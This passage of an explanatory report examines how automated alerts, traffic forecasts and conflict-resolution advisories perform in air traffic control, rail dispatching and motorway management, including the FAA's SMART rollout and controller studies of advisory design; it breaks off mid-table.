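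At the same airport in April 2024, a controller cleared four airliners to cross a runway shortly after another controller had cleared a Swiss flight to take off from it. This time ASDE-X gave no alert because, according to NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California*, the Swiss aircraft never reached the speed and acceleration at which the software treats an aircraft as departing. The threshold presumably prevents false alerts about aircraft that are moving on a runway but not taking off. Nobody was hurt, and an alert at a lower speed might have been unnecessary, but the tower did not have the warning as a backup.

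An alert helps only if the operator notices it. On 2 January 2024, a coastguard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport without permission and a landing Japan Airlines jet hit it, killing five of the six people on the coastguard aircraft. The runway monitoring system had detected the problem and displayed a warning for 1 minute 8 seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but the warning had no sound. It appeared on a secondary screen, where the controller did not notice it, according to *A359-DH8C Tokyo Haneda Japan 2024*. The inquiry also found that the safety margins in the system's calculations could trigger warnings when there was no danger. Adding a sound would make real warnings much harder to miss, but the false alarms would then be more disruptive.

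On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport collided with a fire truck that was crossing the runway. NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) records that both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital. The airport's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, gave no warning. The truck was in a group of seven emergency vehicles, none of which had a transponder. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by FOD News, the system could not reliably determine the vehicles' positions and so could not relate the truck's path to the jet's. The Federal Aviation Administration had recommended transponders for such vehicles in May 2025 but had not required them.

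An alert might not have prevented the collision. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, the controller cleared the truck to cross when the jet was about a quarter of a mile from the runway, told the truck to stop eight seconds later, and repeated the instruction eight seconds after that. The controller had apparently seen the danger by the first stop instruction, so an alert in the tower would have gained time only if it had come within those first eight seconds. Red lights at the runway entrance, which warn drivers directly, stayed on until about three seconds before the impact. PBS reports that the lights are designed to go off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in March that investigators needed to do more work to establish whether an alert could have prevented the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The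 preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

### Do false alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

The "cry-wolf" effect is the tendency of people who have heard many false alarms to respond late to a true one, or not at all. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar recordings of 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed its path, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

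Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true alerts or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

False alerts may have done so little harm because these controllers were already watching the traffic and could quickly judge whether an alert was worth acting on. British controllers in Procter and Rouncefield's study similarly described learning which situations produce false warnings. The result may not hold for someone who depends on the alarm to find the problem, such as a road operator with hundreds of cameras or a signaller who cannot see the failed equipment. The comparison also covered only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and training as well as in false alerts. Radar recordings cannot show how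 much attention the false alerts took from other work.

Other studies have found very different proportions of unhelpful alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en-route airspace at US facilities were nuisance alerts, as were 44 per cent of those near airports and 91 per cent of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. Kearney and colleagues cite a figure of 12 per cent for false alerts in the five-country European system.

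*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace to be false. With only two genuine alerts, the records could not show whether controllers had stopped responding to real ones. The researchers' concern that controllers may stop responding is reasonable, because people who see so few genuine alerts cannot learn from experience that the alarm is worth answering.

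The differences reflect definitions as well as equipment. An alert can be correct by the software's rules but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem. A centre that wants to know how well its alarm works has to decide which alerts count as false, then measure its own alerts.

### Incident detection on the road

The most complete official figures come from England, where radar scans motorways without a hard shoulder for stopped vehicles and alerts an operator. National Highways, which runs the roads, tests the system by comparing a day of camera footage from each stretch with the radar's alerts.

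In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 85 per cent, against a target of 80 per cent, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). Five per cent of alerts were false, and detection took 16.2 seconds on average. Of the vehicles it detected, 88 per cent triggered an alert within 20 seconds, which is only about 75 per cent of all the vehicles that stopped.

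Detection is also worse on some stretches than the national average, and six of the 25 missed the target. One part of the M1 has missed it three years in a row, with 76 per cent of stopped vehicles detected in 2025. That figure is based on only 29 vehicles, and two more detections would have met the target, but three poor results are harder to attribute to chance. Highways' *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reported that the system detected only 67.5 per cent of stopped vehicles in 2022, and it has improved considerably since then.

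The best public figures on AI systems that combine cameras, road sensors and vehicle data come from US state transport departments. The Federal Highway Administration's *2025 Program Report* (2026) collects results from projects the agency has funded. In Missouri, software analysed camera footage of a busy interstate near St Louis. Its alerts were consistently at least 80 per cent accurate and reached 95 per cent in April 2023. The software and a tool that used vehicle data together gave earlier notice than the existing sources in 45 per cent of recorded cases, with a median saving of 10 minutes.

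Software whose alerts are accurate can still miss many incidents. Delaware's transportation department found that its system detected 69 per cent of incidents overall, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The rate was 87 per cent on Interstate 95, which has many sensors, and 56 per cent on Route 1. Detection was least reliable at night, when a crash may not slow traffic noticeably. Detecting an incident took 14 minutes and 33 seconds on average, against a target of 10 minutes, though the department's older equipment caused most of the delay. The department concluded that the algorithms did not yet meet its accuracy standards.

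Tennessee's results are harder to interpret. The state's summary reports a 7 per cent rise in the event detection rate after new equipment and AI software were installed. But in the final AI phase, the number of incidents detected fell by 5 per cent eastbound and 2 per cent westbound. Crashes on the road also fell, so there may have been fewer incidents to detect. A count of detections is of little use without an independent count of incidents, such as the one England's camera footage provides.

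The Missouri project also tried to predict where crashes would happen, which is much harder because a crash is very unlikely at any given place and time. By October 2023, a predicted crash occurred in 10.9 per cent of the risk areas shown to operators, up from 1.4 per cent in February 2022. Operators might reasonably use such a prediction to position a patrol, but not to close a lane.

These agencies were not selling a product, but they were evaluating their own projects. The US data are also old for AI software, since Missouri's are from 2022 and 2023 and Tennessee's end in 2024. Current systems may do better, but an agency should still test them on its own roads and with its own cameras, including at night.

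### When the machine finds the conflict

If detectors become good enough, controllers could stop looking for conflicts and only solve the ones the software finds. NASA tested part of this idea in 2015 with eight retired US controllers, who averaged about 25 years' experience. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, compared two ways of working in a simulated sector. In one, the controllers watched the radar as usual and pressed keys when they spotted a conflict. In the other, the screen showed no aircraft until the software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted.

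Controllers gave an instruction to solve a conflict within 30 seconds in 59 per cent of cases when they had found it themselves, and in 49 per cent when the software had found it. The gap was 10 percentage points in normal traffic and 13 points with 20 per cent more traffic. It appeared both for aircraft flying level and for those climbing or descending, though far fewer conflicts involved the latter.

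The likely reason is that controllers who look for conflicts themselves also learn where the other aircraft are, so they already know which turns would put one aircraft in another's way. Screen recordings showed that controllers working without automatic detection fitted their solutions into a larger plan, and sometimes waited so that one instruction would make the next few easier. With automatic detection, they tended to "see and fix" each conflict as it appeared.

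Slower responses were not necessarily less safe. Controllers issued very few solutions with less than 200 seconds left before the aircraft would lose separation when the software detected the conflicts, but many that late when they detected the conflicts themselves. Some of those delays were deliberate, but the software may also have given controllers more time to act. The experiment therefore provides clearer evidence that automated detection reduced controllers' understanding of the traffic than that it reduced safety.

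Mercer and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements favoured the ordinary condition in two ways. Controllers sometimes forgot to press the keys right away, which made their responses look faster than they were. When the blank screen filled with traffic, the labels beside the aircraft often overlapped, so controllers may have had to tidy them before they could act. No real control centre would hide all the traffic, and the researchers never proposed it. They also withheld tools for trying out a solution on screen, and those tools might have made up some of the lost time.

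ERATO's developers avoided this problem by leaving all conflict detection to the controller. A less drastic option is for controllers to keep scanning while the software warns them only about conflicts they have not yet dealt with. Short-term conflict alert already works roughly like this, provided controllers do not scan less carefully because they rely on the alarm.

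## Predicting traffic and planning ahead

Short-term conflict alert gives a controller at most two minutes' warning. Other tools predict traffic from several minutes to several weeks ahead, so that people can act while a small change is still enough to prevent a problem. Predictions are less reliable the further ahead they reach, so the people using them need to know how much to trust each one.

### How close two aircraft will pass

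Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level, one eastbound and one northbound, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and the northbound one is 48 miles away. If neither turns nor changes speed, a tool can calculate their closest approach from the northbound aircraft's position (*r*) and velocity (*v*) relative to the eastbound one.

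*t* = −(*r* · *v*) ÷ (*v* · *v*)

*d* = |*r* + *v* × *t*|

Here *t* is the time until the aircraft are closest and *d* is the distance between them at that moment. The dot means multiplying the two east-west figures, multiplying the two north-south figures and adding the results.

The northbound aircraft starts 40 miles east and 48 miles south of the other, so *r* is (40, −48). Every minute it moves 8 miles west and 8 miles north relative to the other, so *v* is (−8, 8). Then *r* · *v* is −704, *v* · *v* is 128, and *t* is 704 ÷ 128, or 5.5 minutes. At that time the relative position is (−4, −4), so the aircraft pass 5.7 miles apart, 0.7 miles more than the required minimum.

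If the northbound aircraft flies 20 knots faster, the two aircraft pass 4.4 miles apart after 5.4 minutes and are closer than the 5-mile minimum for about 25 seconds. A shift in the wind could cause this 4 per cent change in speed, which is enough to turn a safe crossing into a conflict.

Height is often harder to predict. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains 11,000 feet in 5.5 minutes, but only 8,250 at 1,500 feet a minute. The 2,750-foot difference is nearly three times the minimum vertical separation. The climb rate depends partly on the aircraft's weight, which ground software often has to estimate.

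### Showing the uncertainty

A display that showed only 5.7 miles would make the crossing look safer than it is. If the northbound aircraft flew only about 10 knots faster than predicted, the gap would shrink to 5 miles. If its speed could be 20 knots higher or lower than predicted, the tool could instead show a range of 4.4 to 7.0 miles, so the controller would know to monitor the pair.

A probability is more compact. If errors in the predicted speed follow a bell curve, the chance of losing separation is 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 knots, about 15 per cent with 10 knots, and 30 per cent with 20 knots. The best estimate is 5.7 miles in all three cases, but a controller might reasonably ignore the pair at 2 per cent and act at once at 30 per cent.

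Probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 15 per cent of aircraft pairs with a predicted risk of 15 per cent would lose separation if controllers did not step in. Because controllers do step in, a centre cannot check this by counting losses of separation, but it can compare predicted and actual positions for flights that received no new instructions.

Some evidence suggests that people use such information well. In 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported experiments in which students decided whether to treat roads against ice. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only a predicted temperature. But the students lacked an operator's experience and didn't have to answer radio calls while deciding. A controller handling 20 aircraft may not have time to read a percentage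 for each one, so a tool might show the range only for pairs of aircraft near the separation limit.

A picture is quicker to read but easier to misread. The widening cone on a hurricane map shows where the storm's centre might go, but many people think it shows the storm growing. Controllers could misread a widening band ahead of an aircraft in the same way and keep other flights out of airspace that is probably free.

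### Trying a change before making it

A "what if" function, such as ERATO's, repeats the calculation for a change the operator is considering. For the two aircraft above, with the northbound one flying at 500 knots, it would give these results:

| Change to the northbound aircraft | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 miles |
| Slow to 480 knots now | 5.7 miles |
| Turn 5 degrees left now, to pass behind | 7.2 miles |
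| Make the same turn in two minutes | 6.2 miles |
| Make the same turn in four minutes | 5.1 miles |
| Turn 5 degrees right now | 1.5 miles |

The controller can see at once that a right turn makes the conflict worse and that waiting four minutes uses up almost all the margin.

These figures assume that the aircraft changes course or speed instantly, but the controller has to find a gap on the radio, the pilot has to read the instruction back, and the aircraft takes time to respond. A useful function allows for this delay. It also checks the new path against every other flight, because a turn that solves one conflict can create another.

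### How far ahead to look

Looking further ahead gives the controller less disruptive options, as the turns in the table show, but it also produces more warnings about conflicts that would not have happened. A speed error of 10 knots puts an aircraft 0.9 miles from its predicted position after 5.5 minutes, 3.3 miles after 20 minutes and 10 miles after an hour. Ten miles is twice the separation minimum, so a tool can hardly predict an hour ahead which two aircraft will conflict.

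A prediction tool can estimate how busy a sector will be even when it cannot predict which flights will enter it. Suppose 50 flights each have an 80 per cent chance of entering a sector during a particular hour. If their delays are independent, the total will usually be between 34 and 46, because individual errors largely cancel out. But a storm affects many flights in the same way at the same time, so the forecast can be wrong for all of them together.

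| Time ahead | What a tool can usefully predict | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes | Two aircraft about to lose separation | An immediate turn or change of level |
| About 5 to 20 minutes | Pairs that may conflict | A small turn, a speed change or a capped climb |
| 1 to 6 hours | Overloaded sectors | Routes, departure times and how sectors are split |
| Days to months | Schedules that exceed capacity | Timetables and staffing |

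Flow planning up to seven days before a flight also gives people ample time to review automated recommendations, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

### SMART, the FAA's planning system

The largest current attempt to plan traffic further ahead is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency chose the company Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 to supply two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services will become the core of the national command centre and estimate how traffic compares with capacity. SMART works within it and suggests changes to schedules and routes, ideally before aircraft depart. The 12-year, $875 million contract pays for both.

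The FAA argues that it needs SMART because its staff react to congestion they could prevent. They have to piece together weather and airport capacity from numerous screens and spreadsheets. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that no FAA facility has a single picture of the whole national airspace, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the streams also cover turbulence, winds and runway closures, and compared using the tool to seeing four or five moves ahead in chess, KUNR reports. The number of streams is weak evidence of how good the forecasts are, since some streams may overlap and others may be unreliable.

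At the launch, the FAA spoke of planning hours, days and even weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Officials had earlier envisioned predicting airspace conditions up to six months ahead, according to Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Six months ahead, software can detect that airlines have scheduled too many departures for one hour, but it cannot predict where a particular thunderstorm will be.

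FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes identifying "potential conflicts before they occur", but "conflicts" here mostly refers to clashes between airlines' plans and the available capacity. The fact sheet describes SMART as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for separating aircraft.

FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the airspace concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). These managers know about their own staffing and the day's problems, but they may not know why the specialists in Washington want a flight moved or what problems a refusal would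 cause elsewhere in the country.

### From Washington to the whole country in 50 days

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that the agency would "slow roll" the system, and that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas. The FAA planned a 90-day validation period, until around 20 December. On 10 November, it announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

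By then SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, according to FAA figures reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). The rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. But there were fewer than four reroutes a day in a region whose three airports handle well over a thousand daily flights, so any effect on delays there was probably small.

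The reported figures also lack a baseline. The 10 minutes could be the difference between the new route and the one the airline filed, which is fairly easy to estimate. The figure could also include a delay that SMART predicted on the original route. Nobody can observe a delay that the flight avoided, so the saving would then depend on the accuracy of SMART's forecast.

The FAA also has not said how many recommendations local managers refused, whether the rerouted flights delayed others, or how often the predicted congestion appeared where nobody intervened. Experienced traffic flow managers might have found some of the same reroutes with their old tools. The results suggest that SMART can find useful shortcuts, but they don't show that it predicts congestion better than existing methods or that its recommendations would work as well during storms across the whole country.

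Bedford gave Congress another example on 1 December. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. That is a plausible use for the tool, but to support the claim, the FAA would need to show what SMART predicted that day and how often it has predicted storms that did not arrive.

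### The dispute over SMART

On the day of the launch, Congressman Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, called for an immediate suspension. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. Beyer still helped lead a 9 October letter in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool.

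The letter, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, asks for much of the information missing from the FAA's results. The lawmakers wanted to know:

- whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, and whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date
- which AI models SMART uses, and how well they perform in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage
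- how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether they can override it after their managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records this
- which measurements would decide whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded.

They also asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as high-impact AI. US government policy puts AI used in traffic control systems in that category and requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The FAA's description of SMART as a planning layer could therefore affect which safeguards apply.

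The lawmakers said several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. It said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool and so could not say how it would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Airlines for America, which represents major airlines, praised the project and said it could improve safety as well as efficiency.

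On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both systems. They worried that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Hallucination usually refers to language models inventing facts, so the danger would be relevant if SMART uses one to summarise data or write recommendations. A purely numerical forecast would be more likely to fail by mispredicting a storm or a queue, and the FAA could measure those errors directly.

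The FAA expanded SMART nationwide before lawmakers had answers to their questions about it. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that 24 House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" in a letter on 24 November and asked for the data behind the decision. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. It had already ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

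At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART, now with airlines that use it to find better routes for their flight plans. He said the agency had expanded the tool because airlines and others in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. He added that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that the project has its own safety officer. When Congressman Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any.

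Buckendorf invited critics to look at the software because he thought much of the scepticism came from not knowing how it works. Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". A demonstration can show that a person approves each recommendation, but not how often the recommendations are right.

SMART's separation from controllers' systems is a good answer to the fear that it could steer an aircraft into danger, but a weaker answer to concerns about workload. A rerouted flight enters another controller's sector, and if the forecast has underestimated the traffic there, that controller has to handle the extra aircraft. Congressman Rick Larsen also objected at the hearing that if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, the aviation unions should be saying so too, but they were saying the opposite.

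The lawmakers had the stronger argument about validation, based on what the FAA had made public by early December. The FAA had expanded SMART before publishing the results or the standards for judging them, although nobody had shown that SMART was dangerous.

### Drawing the future of a railway

Railways have long planned traffic on a time-distance graph. The horizontal axis shows time and the vertical axis shows distance along the route, so each train appears as a sloping line. A steeper line means a faster train, and a flat section means a stopped train. If two lines cross where there is only one track, the trains are in conflict.

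Suppose stations A and B are 12 kilometres apart on a single track, and trains can pass each other only at the stations. A passenger train is due to leave A at 10:00 and reach B at 10:06. A freight train is due to leave B at 10:08 and reach A at 10:16. If the passenger train runs 11 minutes late, it will leave at 10:11 and arrive at 10:17. Redrawing its line shows that it would meet the freight train at about 10:13, about 4 kilometres from A, so one of them has to wait.

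With a two-minute margin between trains, the dispatcher can hold the freight train until 10:19, making it 11 minutes late, or let it go first and delay the passenger train by another seven minutes, until 10:18. Letting the freight train go first adds less total delay but may make passengers miss a connection. The graph also shows where each choice causes the next problem further along the line.

In the Swedish design by Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues, the dispatcher plans by editing a graph of this kind. To let the passenger train go first, the dispatcher drags the freight train's line to the right, and the graph shows any new conflicts. The software then follows the edited graph, so the dispatcher doesn't have to work out a solution on one screen and enter it on another. The Swedish rail authority tried out STEG, a system based on this research, at its Norrköping control centre in the late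 2000s.

The plan can also help drivers if they can see it. The freight driver can slow down early and arrive as the track clears, which wastes less energy than stopping at a red signal. But the plan has to be up to date. If a dispatcher agrees a change by phone and forgets to enter it, the software will carry out the old plan. British signallers turn automatic route setting off during serious disruption because of the same weakness.

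A thin line on the graph also makes a train's timing look more certain than it is. The freight train may be slow to start, or passengers may take longer than usual to board. Planners usually allow for such delays with margins such as the two minutes above. A wide band around each line would show the uncertainty more accurately, but on a busy route the bands would soon overlap and hide the plan.

Swiss Federal Railways has a traffic management system that monitors trains in real time and offers different routes, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, and Germany's Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Researchers are also training AI agents to reschedule trains in simulations. None of this work shows how well dispatchers judge an uncertain forecast, and results from air traffic control may not apply to rail dispatchers. An early guess about a train is easy to correct until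 the train passes the last station where others can overtake it, and hard to correct after that.

### Forecasting congestion on the road

Road forecasts predict queues and speeds for groups of vehicles, typically 15 minutes to an hour ahead. Some software compares current sensor readings with those from similar past days, which works well for an ordinary rush hour. Other software starts from current traffic and simulates the network faster than real time. Simulation is better suited to a crash or closure that has no close match in the records, but it needs a realistic model of how drivers will react.

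A simple calculation shows what such a forecast can add. Suppose a motorway can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour and 5,000 are arriving. A crash blocks a lane and cuts capacity to 3,600, so the queue grows by 1,400 vehicles an hour. If the lane reopens after 30 minutes, 700 vehicles are waiting. The road can then carry 1,000 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another 42 minutes to clear. If the lane reopens after 45 minutes, the queue reaches 1,050 vehicles and takes 63 minutes to clear.

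The same crash is much worse just before the rush hour. If 5,800 vehicles an hour are arriving, a 30-minute closure leaves a queue of 1,100, which shrinks by only 200 an hour until demand falls. Grenoble's operators judged this difference mostly from experience, so even a basic forecast might help a newcomer.

The forecast depends heavily on when the closed lane will reopen. The operator may have a better estimate of this than the software after talking to the police or the recovery crew, so a forecasting tool should let the operator enter an estimate and change it. The operator can then compare the forecasts for reopening in 30 minutes and in 45, and decide whether to warn drivers further back, move a recovery vehicle closer or start a diversion before the queue reaches the previous junction.

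Accuracy figures for road forecasts are easy to misread. IBM reported in 2007 that a pilot in Singapore had predicted traffic up to an hour ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy. But traffic on most roads changes little in 15 minutes, so a forecast that repeated the current speeds could also score well. Forecasts help operators most when traffic is about to change, as a queue forms or clears, so buyers should ask for separate results for those periods.

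Acting on a forecast changes the outcome. Drivers diverted around a predicted queue can all take the same alternative road and block that instead. If the predicted queue doesn't form after an operator diverts traffic, the forecast may have been wrong or the diversion may have worked. A control centre therefore has to record what its operators did after each forecast, or it will count some of their successes as the software's mistakes.

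## Recommending an action

Once a tool has predicted a conflict, it can recommend a way to avoid it. In the earlier example of two crossing aircraft, the northbound one was flying at 500 knots and due to pass 4.4 miles from the other. Turning it left now by 3 degrees would increase the gap to 6.1 miles, by 5 degrees to 7.2 miles, and by 10 degrees to 10 miles. All three turns meet the 5-mile minimum, but a larger turn lengthens the flight more in exchange for more room if the wind changes. The controller could also slow the northbound aircraft, change its level or move the eastbound one instead.

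An advisory recommends one of these actions. The tool's designer has to decide what makes an action best, whether to show the alternatives, when the advisory appears and whether the operator can change it.

### One answer or several

AWARE, a European research project, built a tool that recommends a single action. Its conflict solver follows fixed rules, which Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*. For each conflict, the solver tries a set of manoeuvres for both aircraft, such as flying directly to a later waypoint, climbing or descending by 1,000 or 2,000 feet, or staying level until the other aircraft has passed. It discards those that would cause another conflict and ranks the rest by safety first, then by the effect on the flight's time and fuel, then by the size of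 any change in level.

In one test with Swiss traffic, the tool tried nine manoeuvres for a pair of aircraft two minutes from their closest approach. Seven failed because they led to a conflict. The other two each sent the same aircraft directly to a later waypoint, and the tool recommended the nearer waypoint because it changed the route less.

Controllers tried the tool at the Malmö control centre in Sweden in November 2025. The recommended manoeuvre appeared in a small window beside the aircraft, and the controllers clicked to accept or cancel it. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed nine controllers from several air navigation providers. Many wanted a choice of solutions in light or moderate traffic, so they could pick one that suited local conditions and their own style. In heavy traffic, some would accept a single answer if they trusted the tool and could apply it quickly. The controllers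 also asked for a "what if" function.

These are opinions about a prototype, and the trial did not measure whether a list leads to better decisions than a single answer. A list also wouldn't have fixed the tool's main limitation, which was that its designers had left out speed changes and turns onto a new heading because of their complexity. The controllers said they normally try a turn, a direct route or a speed change first, and consider a change of level more intrusive.

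The order of a list matters too. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) found that some pilots choosing from a table of options considered only the first few rows. In the versions with AI recommendations, those rows held the recommended options. A list gives the operator more choice than a single answer, but whatever is at the top may still act as a recommendation.

### Before or after the operator has a plan

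Other pilots in that study worked out their own options first and kept the recommendation as a fallback. A designer can encourage this by showing advice only on request. NASA tested this approach in a 2012 simulation with five experienced controllers, each working a busy sector near Cleveland. Traffic was about 50 per cent heavier than normal, and half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link.

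*Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, describes several ways the controllers could request a solution. If they clicked on a conflict in a list, the software could move either aircraft. They could click on the conflict warning beside an aircraft to have the software move that one if possible, or on its altitude to request a change of level. A controller could therefore choose which aircraft to move and let the software work out the rest. Controllers specified an aircraft in 88 per cent of requests.

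The controllers used the tool for 22 per cent of the conflicts displayed to them and rejected 54 per cent of the 258 solutions the researchers analysed. Even so, they rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average. All five ranked it first or second among their tools, and they kept using it at the same rate through all six runs.

Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes requested a solution to see how it would affect the surrounding traffic, then used what they learned to choose another. After a rejection, they most often tried moving the other aircraft. Some rejections also had practical reasons. Controllers rejected 74 per cent of solutions for aircraft they had to instruct by voice, compared with 47 per cent for those with a data link. They rejected 75 per cent of solutions that moved an aircraft under another controller, which would have required calling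 that controller first.

The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of a tool that gives advice on request. A rejected suggestion may have been useful, and it doesn't interrupt the controller, who asked for it. But five people are a small sample, and their use of the tool varied widely. One used it for 6 per cent of conflicts and another for 34 per cent.

The FAA tested a third approach, in which advice appeared in a menu as soon as the controller began to enter a clearance. By then the controller had usually chosen an aircraft and a type of manoeuvre, so the menu helped with the details. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (2013), Hah, Willems and colleagues found that 12 controllers had fewer short-term conflict alerts with this advice, which suggests they solved conflicts earlier. The advice did not change their workload or the time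 and distance aircraft flew in the sector. All 12 found it useful, though some found it less useful when they were very busy.

Most of the controllers also thought the menus contained too much information and took too many steps. Some of the levels recommended as best were wrong for an aircraft's direction of flight, because eastbound and westbound traffic normally use different levels. The controllers ignored these and spent extra time looking for another level. An optimiser can produce a conflict-free but useless solution if it leaves out a routine rule like this one.

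These experiments used different tools and traffic, so comparing them cannot show the best time to give advice. Advice that comes before the operator has a plan can save the work of finding one, while later advice is more like a second opinion.

### The optimum or the operator's habit

The Malmö controllers gave the example of a tool that recommends letting two aircraft cross 7 miles apart. This is safe where the minimum is 5 miles, but a controller who is used to leaving more room may feel obliged to keep watching the pair, which adds work.

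Researchers use the term "conformance" for how closely an advisory matches what the individual operator would have chosen. A familiar solution should be quicker to check, but a tool that copies an operator also copies their weaknesses. An optimiser may find a shorter route that the operator would have missed, although the operator may need longer to see that it is safe.

An earlier European project, MUFASA, tested conformance by recording how 16 controllers solved a series of conflicts, then later showing them disguised replays of their own solutions as if software had produced them. Westin, Borst and colleagues write in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other solutions, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

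In a later experiment, the non-matching advice was based on how another controller solved conflicts. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that controllers accepted 77.8 per cent of the advisories that matched their own style and 66.7 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason they rejected more than a fifth of the matching advisories is that people do not always solve the same problem in the same way.

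A replay is possible only in an experiment. A working tool has to advise on traffic the controller has never seen, so it needs a model that predicts what the controller would do.

### MAHALO's three kinds of advice

The MAHALO project tried to build such models. Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part in its main experiment. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

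Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts without advice. These were six situations repeated six times, rotated on the screen so that controllers would not recognise them. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled the routine work in two of the situations. In one, the two aircraft's paths met at 68 degrees, and in the other at 134. The software recommended a new heading for one of the aircraft, based on one of three models:

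- a personal model, which followed that controller's own earlier solutions
- a group model, trained on the solutions of many controllers
- an optimised model, which ignored what controllers had done and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers also varied the advisory's transparency, or how much of the reasoning behind it controllers could see. The simplest version was a line showing the recommended heading. A second version added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and a third also explained the solution in words and gave the distance it aimed for. Each controller saw all nine combinations of the three models and three versions in both situations.

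Controllers could accept the advisory, shift the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. The researchers recorded these responses and how long they took, and asked the controllers how much they agreed with the advisory.

| Trial and crossing angle | Distance the optimised advisory aimed for | Which advisories controllers agreed with most |
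|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
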